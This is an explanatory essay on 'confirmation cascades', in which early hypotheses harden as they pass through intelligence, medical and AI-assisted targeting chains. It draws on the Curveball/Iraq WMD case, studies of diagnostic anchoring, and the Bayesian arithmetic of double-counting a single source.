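# Confirmation cascades in intelligence analysis and AI-assisted decisions to act

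## The path from first report to decision

In a confirmation cascade, confidence in an early hypothesis grows as successive stages of analysis build on it without independent support. A stage is one step between the first report and the decision, and a person, a team or a machine can carry it out. The process starts from a seed hypothesis, the first explanation anyone puts forward. Someone writes it down, a colleague works the note into a longer paper, a third person quotes the paper, and the people in charge end up with a firm belief based on little more than the first person knew. The phrase "confirmation cascade" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term.

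Intelligence services have met this problem under other names. In 2002 the US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had active programmes to make weapons of mass destruction, partly because of a fault that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) calls "layering". In a few significant instances, analysts had built new judgements on old ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments". The error grew over time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, and little fresh evidence came in to check it. After 1998 the CIA had no human source of its own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons programmes. The error in Iraq developed over years, but something similar can happen within hours, as it did before the US drone strike that killed ten civilians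 in Kabul in August 2021.

### The stages of the chain

Intelligence work exists because decision-makers cannot go and look for themselves. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, says leaders delegate both gathering information and interpreting it to a service that can photograph a missile site or recruit a source.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* divides intelligence work into four steps: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. US doctrine has six categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists as planning and direction; collection; processing and exploitation; analysis and production; dissemination and integration; and evaluation and feedback. Both schemes describe how an organisation runs from week to week, with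 every part going on at once. A single piece of evidence mostly travels one way, so a chain describes its path better.

| Stage | Work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A sensor, an intercept or a human source picks something up | Raw data |
| Processing | Specialists or software translate, sort and label the data | A labelled item |
| Analysis | An analyst works out what the item probably means | A written note |
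| Assessment | An analyst or a team combines notes into a judgement | A conclusion with a level of confidence |
| Recommendation | Staff turn the conclusion into options | A briefing, often with a preferred option |
| Decision | A commander or an official chooses | An order, or a decision to wait |

In a small unit one person may cover three of these stages, and an urgent report can skip some. In large services the separation is deliberate. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, gives the reasons. Collection takes specialised skills, such as running the system that transmits satellite images, and keeping analysts at a distance protects the original sources if an adversary gets hold of the finished product. At the other end, a gap between analysts and policy makers lets the analyst concentrate on what is true, without worrying about what is convenient. (In practice,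 Hastie adds, the lines blur, and analysts can feel a temptation to give customers the answer they want.)

Analysts must judge the credibility of information they did not gather. Hastie connects this with "cascaded" inference, in which each conclusion becomes the premise of the next. Done properly, such reasoning should make people more careful as the chain lengthens. If the sensor may have misread and the analyst may have misinterpreted the reading, a conclusion that needs both to be right is less certain than either step alone. In a confirmation cascade, people instead become more confident as the chain lengthens.

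One safeguard in the US scheme is its last category, evaluation and feedback. Hastie's account gives little reason to rely on it, because feedback in intelligence is rare and unreliable. Many outcomes stay unknown for years or forever, and a government's own action can change the outcome that the analysts were trying to predict. A team that raids a building and finds it empty may never learn whether someone moved the weapons or there were none. The other safeguard is an instruction to counter enemy deception by confirming earlier analysis with several analytical methods. How much this helps depends on what the methods examine, since two methods applied to the same faulty reading share its fault.

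### Where AI tools now sit

Software now does part of the work at every stage before the decision. Decision-support systems are programs that gather, rank or interpret information for a human decision. The best-documented military one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. A Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

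Image classifiers are used at the processing stage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington think tank, describes vision models that search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each potential target for a human analyst to review. These models are appealing because there are so many images. One analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's satellite images from one commercial firm, Maxar. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, has the same difficulty with its own data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief hopes AI will do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. The yellow box can become the seed hypothesis of a confirmation cascade because the analyst sees this label before forming any view of the picture.

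The next step is data fusion, which combines many feeds on one map. The Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult disconnected systems and carry printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, recalled that gathering the data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysis. Fusion should make some mistakes rarer because it gives people time to think. But it also puts items of very different origin side by side, and a hurried analyst may not notice that two of them came from the same sensor.

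Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are used later in the process. In Maven they answer analysts' questions in plain English and help to draft possible courses of action. A former technology chief of the programme also described them taking in thousands of the vision models' detections and finding patterns across time, in which case the output of one model is used as evidence by another. Language models are also used to produce summaries. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives automated summaries of essential information as an example of how such systems share information with everyone involved.

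Civilian agencies are moving the same way. In a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised AI "coworkers" that would flag trends, edit drafts and help write key judgements, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That distinction is weaker than it sounds, because key judgements are the main conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. The agency has already gone beyond assistance with an intelligence report that AI wrote without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

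At the recommendation stage, Maven's software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to target. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes reports that the Pentagon uses AI more broadly in Iran, to generate hundreds of target recommendations, rank them by importance and evaluate whether an attack would be legal.

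The decision stays with people, at least formally. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." The software is an AI advisor, meaning that it gives assessments or recommendations but does not act. The operator uses its output and either makes the decision or advises the person who does. Cooper's assurance covers only the last stage. By the time the operator sees a target, a classifier may have found it, a fusion platform may have placed it on the map, a language model may have described it, and an algorithm may have ranked the ways of hitting it.

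The pace is also new. According to Pentagon figures in Harper, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, or roughly 340 a day. In exercises, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence covers speed and staffing and includes no error rates. A smaller cell could have fewer handovers at which a caveat gets lost, but it also has fewer people who might object.

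### Neighbouring ideas

Several better-known terms partly overlap with "confirmation cascade". Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. MITRE's *Intelligence After Next* explains that, for intelligence analysts, this means overrating evidence that fits the initial hypothesis and discounting evidence that contradicts it. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information received. For example, an analyst who hears the word "explosives" and then learns that the building's owner sells fertiliser may adjust their initial judgement too little.

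Both happen within one mind, and neither is a sign of incompetence. According to Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, reasoning errors of this general kind are systematic, and most of them appear in experts as well as novices and resist correction. People also do not notice these errors as they happen. Someone looking back on how they reached a conclusion does not feel that the order in which the facts arrived swayed them.

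Bias makes a confirmation cascade more likely, but one can also happen when everyone in the chain is fair-minded and takes the incoming report at face value. If the report does not show what evidence it rests on, each reader will count it as a further reason to believe the claim, and confidence will rise. Training each reader to think more clearly will not fix this problem, because it lies in the information passed between them.

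Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias can strengthen a cascade at any stage where a person reads a machine's output. But cascades can also form without machines, as in the Iraq estimate, where human analysts produced the layering.

The closest equivalent is in medicine, where the same process is called diagnostic momentum, in which a provisional diagnosis is treated as more certain as the patient passes from one clinician to the next. Forensic science has two related terms, "bias snowball" and "bias cascade", which Dror, Morgan and colleagues, in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, treat as distinct sources of bias in forensic decisions.

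A confirmation cascade is most likely to be confused with what economists call an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices. For example, diners might arrive one at a time at two neighbouring restaurants. Each has a private hint about which is better and can see where earlier diners went, but not why. If the first two choose the restaurant on the left, the third may sensibly follow even with a hint that favours the one on the right, and so may everyone after. From then on, the choices add no new information. A clear-headed diner knows this, so confidence in the restaurant stays the same as the queue grows. In a confirmation cascade, confidence keeps rising because later stages count repetition as new support.

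### The warehouse

In a hypothetical case, a military force is looking for bomb-makers in a town. A sensor flags a warehouse as a possible explosives store, but some harmless goods, such as fertiliser, can also trigger the sensor. An analyst who has never seen the building and has no other information about it writes a note about the flag. An AI tool summarises the note, and a briefing officer, the operator in this case, presents the summary to the commander before a raid.

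The commander now has a flag, a note, a summary and a briefing about explosives in the same building, but all four are based on one sensor reading. Nobody has lied, and each person has done roughly what the job requires.

The warehouse may still hold explosives, since a confirmation cascade can end in a true belief. But the cascade leaves people too confident, because they would have been about as sure if the building had been full of fertiliser. Greater confidence would be reasonable if an independent source turned up, meaning one whose report neither derives from nor was shaped by a report already counted. A delivery driver who had seen the crates and knew nothing of the flag would qualify, unlike a second analyst who had read the first one's note.

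How do people become more confident than the evidence justifies when nobody along the way has added new evidence? And why does that excess confidence lead to a raid when the commander could have asked for another look at the building first?

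## How a provisional label hardens as it is handed on

A provisional label hardens partly because people drop its qualifiers as they hand it on, which makes the claim stronger without any new evidence. In the warehouse case, the analyst will probably write "possible explosives store". A summary shortens this to "explosives store", and the commander hears about a building full of explosives.

Medicine is the best field for observing how a provisional label hardens, because patients see a series of clinicians, each clinician writes a dated note, and a scan or biopsy often later shows who was right. Intelligence analysts seldom get that kind of confirmation.

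### From a guess to a finding

The process usually starts sensibly, when a clinician who does not yet know what is wrong writes down a best guess so that the next person has something to work with. Someone copies the guess into a referral or a discharge letter and leaves out the word "possible". The next clinician, who did not see the guess being made, assumes a colleague has established the diagnosis, and so does not order the tests that could have exposed the mistake. The chart then contains no evidence against the diagnosis, and later readers can easily mistake that absence for support.

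The term "diagnosis momentum", now usually "diagnostic momentum", goes back at least to Croskerry (2002), *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, an emergency physician's catalogue of thirty biases. The process begins with an opinion, not necessarily a medical one, about what is causing a patient's symptoms. The opinion passes from a friend or relative to a paramedic, then to a nurse, and may seem almost certain by the time a physician sees the patient. Croskerry writes that "diagnoses may gather momentum without gathering verification." A diagnostic label is convenient shorthand, but anyone who accepts it also accepts someone else's thinking.

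The catalogue distinguishes momentum from premature closure, in which a physician adopts a diagnosis without verifying it properly. Momentum can involve several people, including the patient. The entry cites only a list of Croskerry's own conference talks from 1994 onwards. So the idea came from clinical experience, and in 2002 it had no experiment of its own supporting it.

### The vasculitis that was a tumour

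*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013), a neurologist's commentary for a US government health agency's patient-safety website, describes the case of a 44-year-old man who went into hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain that looked like cancer or an infection, but a biopsy found evidence of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting three other specialties, his doctors settled on a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis of the central nervous system. They gave him steroids and cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system. He improved, and they sent him home.

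For the next month he felt well, although MRI scans showed his lesions getting worse. His doctors slowly reduced the steroids because his symptoms had improved, and another scan showed further progression. Four months after his first visit, he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. He had surgery and chemotherapy but declined rapidly.

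A later review of the chart found that the provisional diagnosis had gradually become certain during outpatient follow-up, both in the notes and in the clinicians' minds. Newman-Toker thinks it was reasonable for the first doctors to start treatment before anyone was sure, because vasculitis explained all the recent symptoms and carries a real risk of stroke. The problem arose at the handovers, where the pathologist's doubts did not adequately reach the treating team and the team's doubts were not passed on to follow-up. Whoever looked at the later scans had a diagnosis supported by a biopsy, but no good record of how unsure the earlier doctors had been.

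The patient then improved on steroids, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis because doctors treat a response to a drug as one more test. But steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them. He might well have felt better with either disease, so his improvement was poor evidence for vasculitis, much as an alert from a sensor that fertiliser can trigger is poor evidence for explosives.

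Newman-Toker suggests that physicians are usually in one of two frames of mind, which may explain why the worsening scans did not lead doctors to reconsider the diagnosis. While physicians are looking for a diagnosis, they admit that they may have the wrong one. Once they are treating it, they doubt only whether the treatment is working. A doctor who is already treating vasculitis can therefore see growing lesions as poorly controlled vasculitis.

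Newman-Toker proposes writing a level of certainty beside every diagnosis, either as a percentage or in words with fixed meanings ("possible" for 26 to 50 percent, "probable" for 76 to 90). Anyone who received the diagnosis would then also see how uncertain it was. Electronic records could require this, though he expects billing concerns to be an obstacle.

An earlier diagnosis would probably not have saved this patient, since more than 95 percent of people with glioblastoma die within three years even with the fullest treatment. But it would have spared him months of the wrong drugs and let him decide how to spend the time he had left.

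A label can also harden through repetition. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a 61-year-old man with burning pain and numbness in his left foot. His doctor attributed this to peripheral neuropathy, or nerve damage, and referred him to a foot clinic. He came back six times in two months, four times to the same doctor and twice to urgent care. Each time the staff repeated the diagnosis and the referral, but he never went to the clinic. Nobody recorded a complete examination of the leg during those visits. The cause was almost certainly a diseased artery. By then the artery was completely blocked, and he lost the leg above the knee.

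There had been good reasons to doubt the label. Neuropathy usually affects both feet, and about 15 percent of primary care patients with foot pain have poor arterial circulation. Etchells thinks the wording mattered, because a clinician is more likely to examine the leg after reading "unexplained progressive left foot pain" than after reading "return visit for peripheral neuropathy," which tends to lead to another referral.

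These cases show that the process can happen, but not how often it does. Safety bodies publish cases that ended badly, not those where a provisional diagnosis hardened in the chart and happened to be right. Newman-Toker also warns that hindsight distorts reviews of this kind. A fair test would need to compare these patients with similar ones who arrived without the label.

### Two words at the triage desk

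The largest comparison of that sort is *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023). It used the records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 facilities of the US Veterans Affairs health system between 2011 and 2018. Every patient already had heart failure and came in short of breath. Doctors usually suspect that the heart failure has flared up, but the cause may also be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that is dangerous to miss.

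Before the doctor sees a patient, a triage nurse writes down the reason for the visit. In most of the visits Ly and colleagues studied, the nurse wrote only that the patient was short of breath. In 4.1 percent, the nurse also mentioned heart failure. All the patients had heart failure, so the mention was accurate, and the doctor could have found the same fact in the chart. Ly and colleagues compared what happened next in visits with and without the mention, adjusting for age, other illnesses, several risk factors for embolism, the severity of the heart failure and the individual physician. The adjustment for physician meant that they were in effect comparing visits to the same doctor.

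| Outcome after adjustment | Nurse mentioned heart failure | Nurse did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, among those tested | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered the blood test commonly used for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism found within 30 days, emergency visit included | 1.2% | 1.1% |

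Testing for embolism fell by about a third (4.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.5 to 5.7). Yet clots turned up in the following month about as often whether or not the nurse had mentioned heart failure (last row of the table). If nurses had tended to mention it when a clot was unlikely, fewer clots should have turned up among those patients, and doctors would have been right to test less. It appears that the label did not pick out safer patients, and that doctors who tested less were finding the same clots later.

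That inference is reasonable but less secure than the size of the database suggests. Only about 4,400 visits had the label. Before adjustment, embolism was found in the emergency department in 0.05 percent of them, or roughly two patients, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the other group's rate. The evidence of delay rests on that handful of people. The drop in testing is much better supported, because it amounts to around 200 patients. The 30-day rates are only roughly equal. The confidence interval runs from about a fifth fewer embolisms in the labelled group than in the others to about a third more. The comparison also assumes that a clot found in week three was already there on the day of the visit.

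Nobody assigned the labels at random, either. A nurse might know that a patient has repeated flare-ups, or might notice swollen legs, and the database would not record it. Or the patient might have told both the nurse and the doctor that it was the heart again, in which case the doctor was responding to the patient, not to the written label. Ly and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. They also expect anchoring to account for only a small share of delayed diagnoses. This fits their figures, because even without the label the emergency department caught only about one embolism in five. After two critics wrote to the journal, Ly and Song (2023) agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* that earlier research on anchoring had dealt with numbers, not diagnoses, and that controlled experiments would help.

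### When researchers assign the label

A few such experiments exist, and they seem at first to disagree. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns in the Netherlands six invented cases written as referral letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested no diagnosis, two suggested the right one and two suggested a plausible wrong one. The interns listed fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether it was right (1.52 on average) or wrong (1.42), than when it suggested none (1.85).

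It did not make them less accurate. They scored 0.46 out of 1 with no suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Their confidence hardly changed (*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* examines the certainty of family physicians). Interns who got a case right had listed about as many possibilities as those who got it wrong.

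This is a counterexample to the simple story, but a weak one. The main analysis covered 39 people with an average age of 24, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. They worked online with no patient waiting. Even without a suggestion, they were wrong more often than not, so a misleading one had limited room to lower their accuracy. When the true diagnosis was a twisted ovary, 2 of 12 interns found it without a suggestion, and 2 of 15 found it when the letter suggested appendicitis. The finding about narrower thinking is also weak, because the interns' lists may differ from what they had in mind when they made each diagnosis. Staal and colleagues asked for the lists only after the interns had diagnosed all six cases, to avoid prompting them to reflect.

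Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, got a very different result in Switzerland. Their participants examined a mannequin with the symptoms of a heart attack, voiced by a hidden physician. When asked why he had come, the "patient" said his family doctor had sent him. He told some participants that the doctor thought it was an emergency, and others that the doctor thought it was a pulmonary embolism. The rest of the script was identical. Participants who heard the wrong diagnosis got five minutes instead of four, so that they had time to check it.

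Among 44 physicians, typically eight to ten years out of medical school, 95 percent recognised the heart attack when they had heard no diagnosis, and 65 percent when they had heard the wrong one. Among medical students, the figures were 92 percent and 27 percent. Meyer and colleagues accepted an answer even if it named a heart attack as only one possibility among others, so the people who failed had not mentioned it at all.

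The label also changed what the physicians did. About half of those who had heard "embolism" ordered a blood test for clots, compared with 17 percent of the others. Those who had heard "embolism" were also much less likely to give nitroglycerine, a heart drug (21 percent compared with 76 percent).

Staal and colleagues suggest that their interns resisted wrong suggestions because beginners reason slowly and analytically. That is hard to believe, because the Swiss students were misled far more often than the physicians. The form of the task is a likelier explanation. A referral letter presents the facts to the reader, whereas participants working with the mannequin had to ask for them. Those who asked whether the pain spread would hear that it went to the left elbow and neck, a classic sign of a heart attack, and physicians who asked were more likely to reach the right answer. Students who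 had named this sign in a questionnaire beforehand were no more likely to ask about it. If this reading is right, a label does most of its harm by affecting which facts people collect, which would also fit the missing embolism tests in the veterans' records. This is still a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

Labels also sway experts who have all the evidence in front of them, so missing evidence cannot be the whole explanation. In Elmore and colleagues' randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), specialists read slides of skin biopsies, then read the same slides more than a year later with another specialist's diagnosis attached. Healio (2022) reports that the trial included 149 specialists and 5,322 readings, and that the specialists moved significantly towards the diagnosis they had been given.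 They shifted towards both more and less severe diagnoses, and sometimes away from correct ones, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The shift was similar among specialists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Most of them still preferred to see the earlier diagnosis before giving a second opinion.

Keeping the qualifier does not entirely stop a label from influencing the next reader. Etchells cites a randomised trial in which physicians read about a patient with chest pain. They were 10 percent more likely to list coronary heart disease as their first impression if they had read that another doctor thought the patient *might* have it.

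Together, the experiments are good evidence that a wrong label can cause a wrong diagnosis as well as shorten the list of alternatives. Two randomised trials found this effect in qualified doctors, one using a simulated emergency and the other using real tissue. The size of the effect is much less certain. The Swiss trial used a single pair of diseases, and Meyer and colleagues stopped the physicians' part early when the difference crossed a preset boundary, which tends to exaggerate effects.

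A wrong diagnosis does not necessarily harm the patient, because a routine test can still catch the mistake if someone orders it. Of the 23 physicians who had heard "embolism", 21 either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, which would most likely have revealed it. Only 54 percent of the students who had heard "embolism" did either.

Labels can also help. When the letter correctly suggested a twisted ovary, 6 of 12 Dutch interns got the case right, three times as many as without it. Clinicians would lose this benefit if they stopped passing on their guesses, but a reader who sees only the name of a disease can't tell a good guess from a bad one.

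The evidence is thinnest on momentum itself, because each of these experiments tests a single handover. None follows a diagnosis through three or four successive clinicians to measure whether each is more certain than the last, or when the word "possible" disappears. The evidence for that part of the process comes from Croskerry's description and from charts like the one in the vasculitis case.

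## How one source comes to count as several

Dropping the word "possible" makes a single report look stronger than it is. People can also become too confident by counting the same report several times. Probability theory gives a rule for how far each piece of evidence should move a belief, so the size of this second mistake can be calculated.

### The arithmetic of the warehouse

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that a claim is true for every nine that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a multiplication:

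odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten warehouses like the one in the example holds explosives, so the commander starts at 10 percent. The sensor flags 80 percent of the warehouses that hold explosives and 20 percent of those that don't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds of explosives from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. Even with a fairly good sensor, then, a flagged warehouse is probably harmless. To check this by counting, take 100 warehouses. The sensor would flag 8 of the 10 with explosives and 18 of the 90 without, so 8 of the 26 flagged warehouses hold explosives.

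The commander then receives the analyst's note, the AI tool's summary and the briefing. If he treats each as new evidence as strong as the flag, he multiplies the odds by 4 three more times. His belief rises to 64 percent after the note, 88 percent after the summary and 97 percent after the briefing.

Given the flag, the correct ratio for the note is how much more likely the analyst is to write it about a flagged warehouse with explosives than about a flagged warehouse without them. An analyst who writes up every flag is equally likely to write it in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the note should not change the estimated probability of explosives.

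Most people in a chain do add some information. An analyst might recognise and drop a few false alarms, writing up 90 percent of the flags over real explosives and 75 percent of the others, which gives the note a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the summary and the briefing each add as much, the probability that explosives are present is 43 percent.

| What the note, summary and briefing each count for | Final odds | Probability of explosives |
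|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (ratio 1) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| A little (ratio 1.2) | 6.9 to 9 | 43% |
| As much as the flag (ratio 4) | 256 to 9 | 97% |

These figures are invented, and few commanders multiply odds before a raid. A real commander would probably discount the repeats somewhat, but a partial discount does not help much because the errors multiply. If he gives each repeat a ratio of only 2, he still reaches 78 percent, and he may order a raid that he would have put off at 43 percent.

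Double counting also makes a belief harder to correct. Suppose a different kind of sensor now finds no explosives, and this result is as strong as the flag. A commander who had counted the flag only once would go from 31 percent back to 10, while the commander who had counted its repeats as new evidence would go only from 97 percent to 88.

### When it is rational to follow the crowd

Economists have studied information cascades, like the queue at the two restaurants, since 1992. That year, Abhijit Banerjee published a model of herd behaviour, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently described much the same thing.

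In the simplest version, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal about whether it is good and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. If each signal is right 80 percent of the time, its likelihood ratio is 4, the same as the warehouse sensor's.

The first person follows their signal, so everyone else can work out what it was. If the first person adopts, the second does too if their own signal is good. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. A second adoption could therefore have come from a coin toss, so an onlooker should give it a ratio of only 1.5. The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour. A third person with a bad signal divides those odds by 4, gets 1.5 to 1, and still adopts. Since the third person would have adopted with either signal, the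 fourth person learns nothing from their choice. The fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after.

Everyone in this queue has reasoned soundly, but the group has left nearly all its evidence unused. By the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues, such a cascade settles on the wrong choice about 14 percent of the time. One person acting alone would be wrong 20 percent of the time, and a thousand people who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong. Cascades also start quickly. Even with very weak signals, one begins within the first ten people more than 99.9 percent of the time.

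These cascades are fragile because everyone can work out how little evidence they rest on. If a public report has a likelihood ratio of 4 against adopting, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, and the next person with a bad signal will refuse to adopt. This is true whether three people or three thousand have already adopted. Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can break the cascade.

Crowds in this model are right 86 percent of the time, and an onlooker who reasons correctly never becomes more than 86 percent sure that the crowd is right. An onlooker who carelessly gives every choice a likelihood ratio of 4 would put the odds that the crowd is right at about a million to one after ten adoptions, and only this onlooker is in a confirmation cascade.

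People can also become too sure when new, independent evidence keeps arriving. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a person who weighs two hypotheses against a series of signals. Whenever a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, there is a fixed chance that they misread it as support. They don't know they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they think they saw.

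If signals are right 60 percent of the time and early bad luck has led a person to favour the wrong hypothesis, 40 percent of later signals will support that hypothesis. If they misread a quarter of the rest, another 15 percent will seem to support it too. Because 55 percent of the signals then appear to confirm the mistake, more evidence tends to make the person surer of it. Rabin and Schrag proved that such a person can become almost certain of something false even with unlimited evidence. Their proof doesn't establish how often real analysts misread evidence.

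### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint paper, on Iraq's weapons. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier, they had written only that it could have them. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found no such weapons and no mobile plants for making them, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. The *Case Study* (2005) by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, traces the change from "could have" to "has" largely to one man's reports.

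An Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, whom US officials code-named Curveball, described germ-weapon factories mounted on trailers. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, would not let the Americans do so, and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense HUMINT Service, which handles human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon service sent out almost 100 reports from him. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should judge whether he was reliable. The analysts decided that his story was plausible, but they had no means of checking his reliability.

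Official wording became firmer over the next two years.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which the agencies "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | Paper by CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director's testimony to senators | "we know" that Iraq has mobile production |
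| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, and "multiple" sources report the mobile plants |

Three new sources came forward, with one report each, but they were not good enough to make firmer wording reasonable. One was another asylum seeker, who took back his story in 2003. Another came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he had described mobile research laboratories but had said nothing about production. The third report came from a foreign service that refused to identify the source.

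People inside the CIA also mistakenly thought there were several sources. By his own account, the head of one CIA division learned in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, when a representative of the foreign service told him so. He passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the same conclusion. He told the Commission that he could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

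Analysts also thought they had corroboration. Satellite images showed buildings where Curveball had said they were, and US contractors confirmed that a plant built to his design would work. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a manager from the CIA's operations side objected that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She was right, because a chemical engineer from Iraq who was making up a story could also place the buildings correctly and sketch a workable plant. If an honest Curveball and a lying one would both pass a test, passing it has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

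The agencies did have one piece of independent evidence, handwritten notes from the mid-1990s suggesting that Iraq had considered mobile fermentation. The notes supported the claim that Iraq was interested in mobile plants, but not that it had any. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without Curveball "you probably could only honestly say" that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts for one.

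Another satellite image was a better test of his story, because a liar might fail it. It showed a wall across the path the trailers had supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, or speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. That speculation is close to the misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model, since it treated evidence against the programme as evidence that Iraq was hiding it. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when he claimed to be working on the mobile programme.

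### Judgements built on judgements

The chemical weapons estimate had a different weakness, in that analysts based one inference on another. They treated one type of tanker truck in satellite images as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They relied on that inference to conclude that Iraq had restarted production and might hold as much as 500 tons of chemical agent, "much of it added in the last year". Their previous estimate had been 10 to 100 tons.

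The Senate committee gives this as an example of layering. It calls building on earlier judgements legitimate and often useful, as long as analysts tell the reader how much uncertainty has accumulated. Readers of the estimate could see the conclusion but not that it depended on the truck. Uncertainty can add up quickly. If each of three inferences has a 70 percent chance of being right given the one before, a conclusion that depends on all three has a 34 percent chance.

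Even the truck sightings were weaker evidence than they seemed. The US more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, much of the apparent rise in activity may have been due to the larger number of pictures.

Layering also connected subjects that looked separate. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on germ weapons led them to reconsider, because they reasoned that a government hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. The inference was fair, but a reader who saw "high confidence" in both chemical and biological weapons would naturally take these as two independent findings, when the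 chemical finding partly depended on the biological one.

The way officials put the estimate together made such dependence hard to see. They had about three weeks, when three to six months is typical, so they began with text from existing papers. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official later defended this by saying that the experts would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. If so, their approval would have had a likelihood ratio of about 1. (The Commission concluded that the short deadline did not substantially affect the judgements.)

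Agreement from foreign services was no more reliable, because Western services had shared reports, and even analysis, without identifying their sources, so several could rely on the same person without knowing it. The Commission also criticised the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning. A "daily drumbeat" of articles on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from one source. Answers to officials' follow-up questions often went out as further articles, so the number of articles partly reflected officials' interest.

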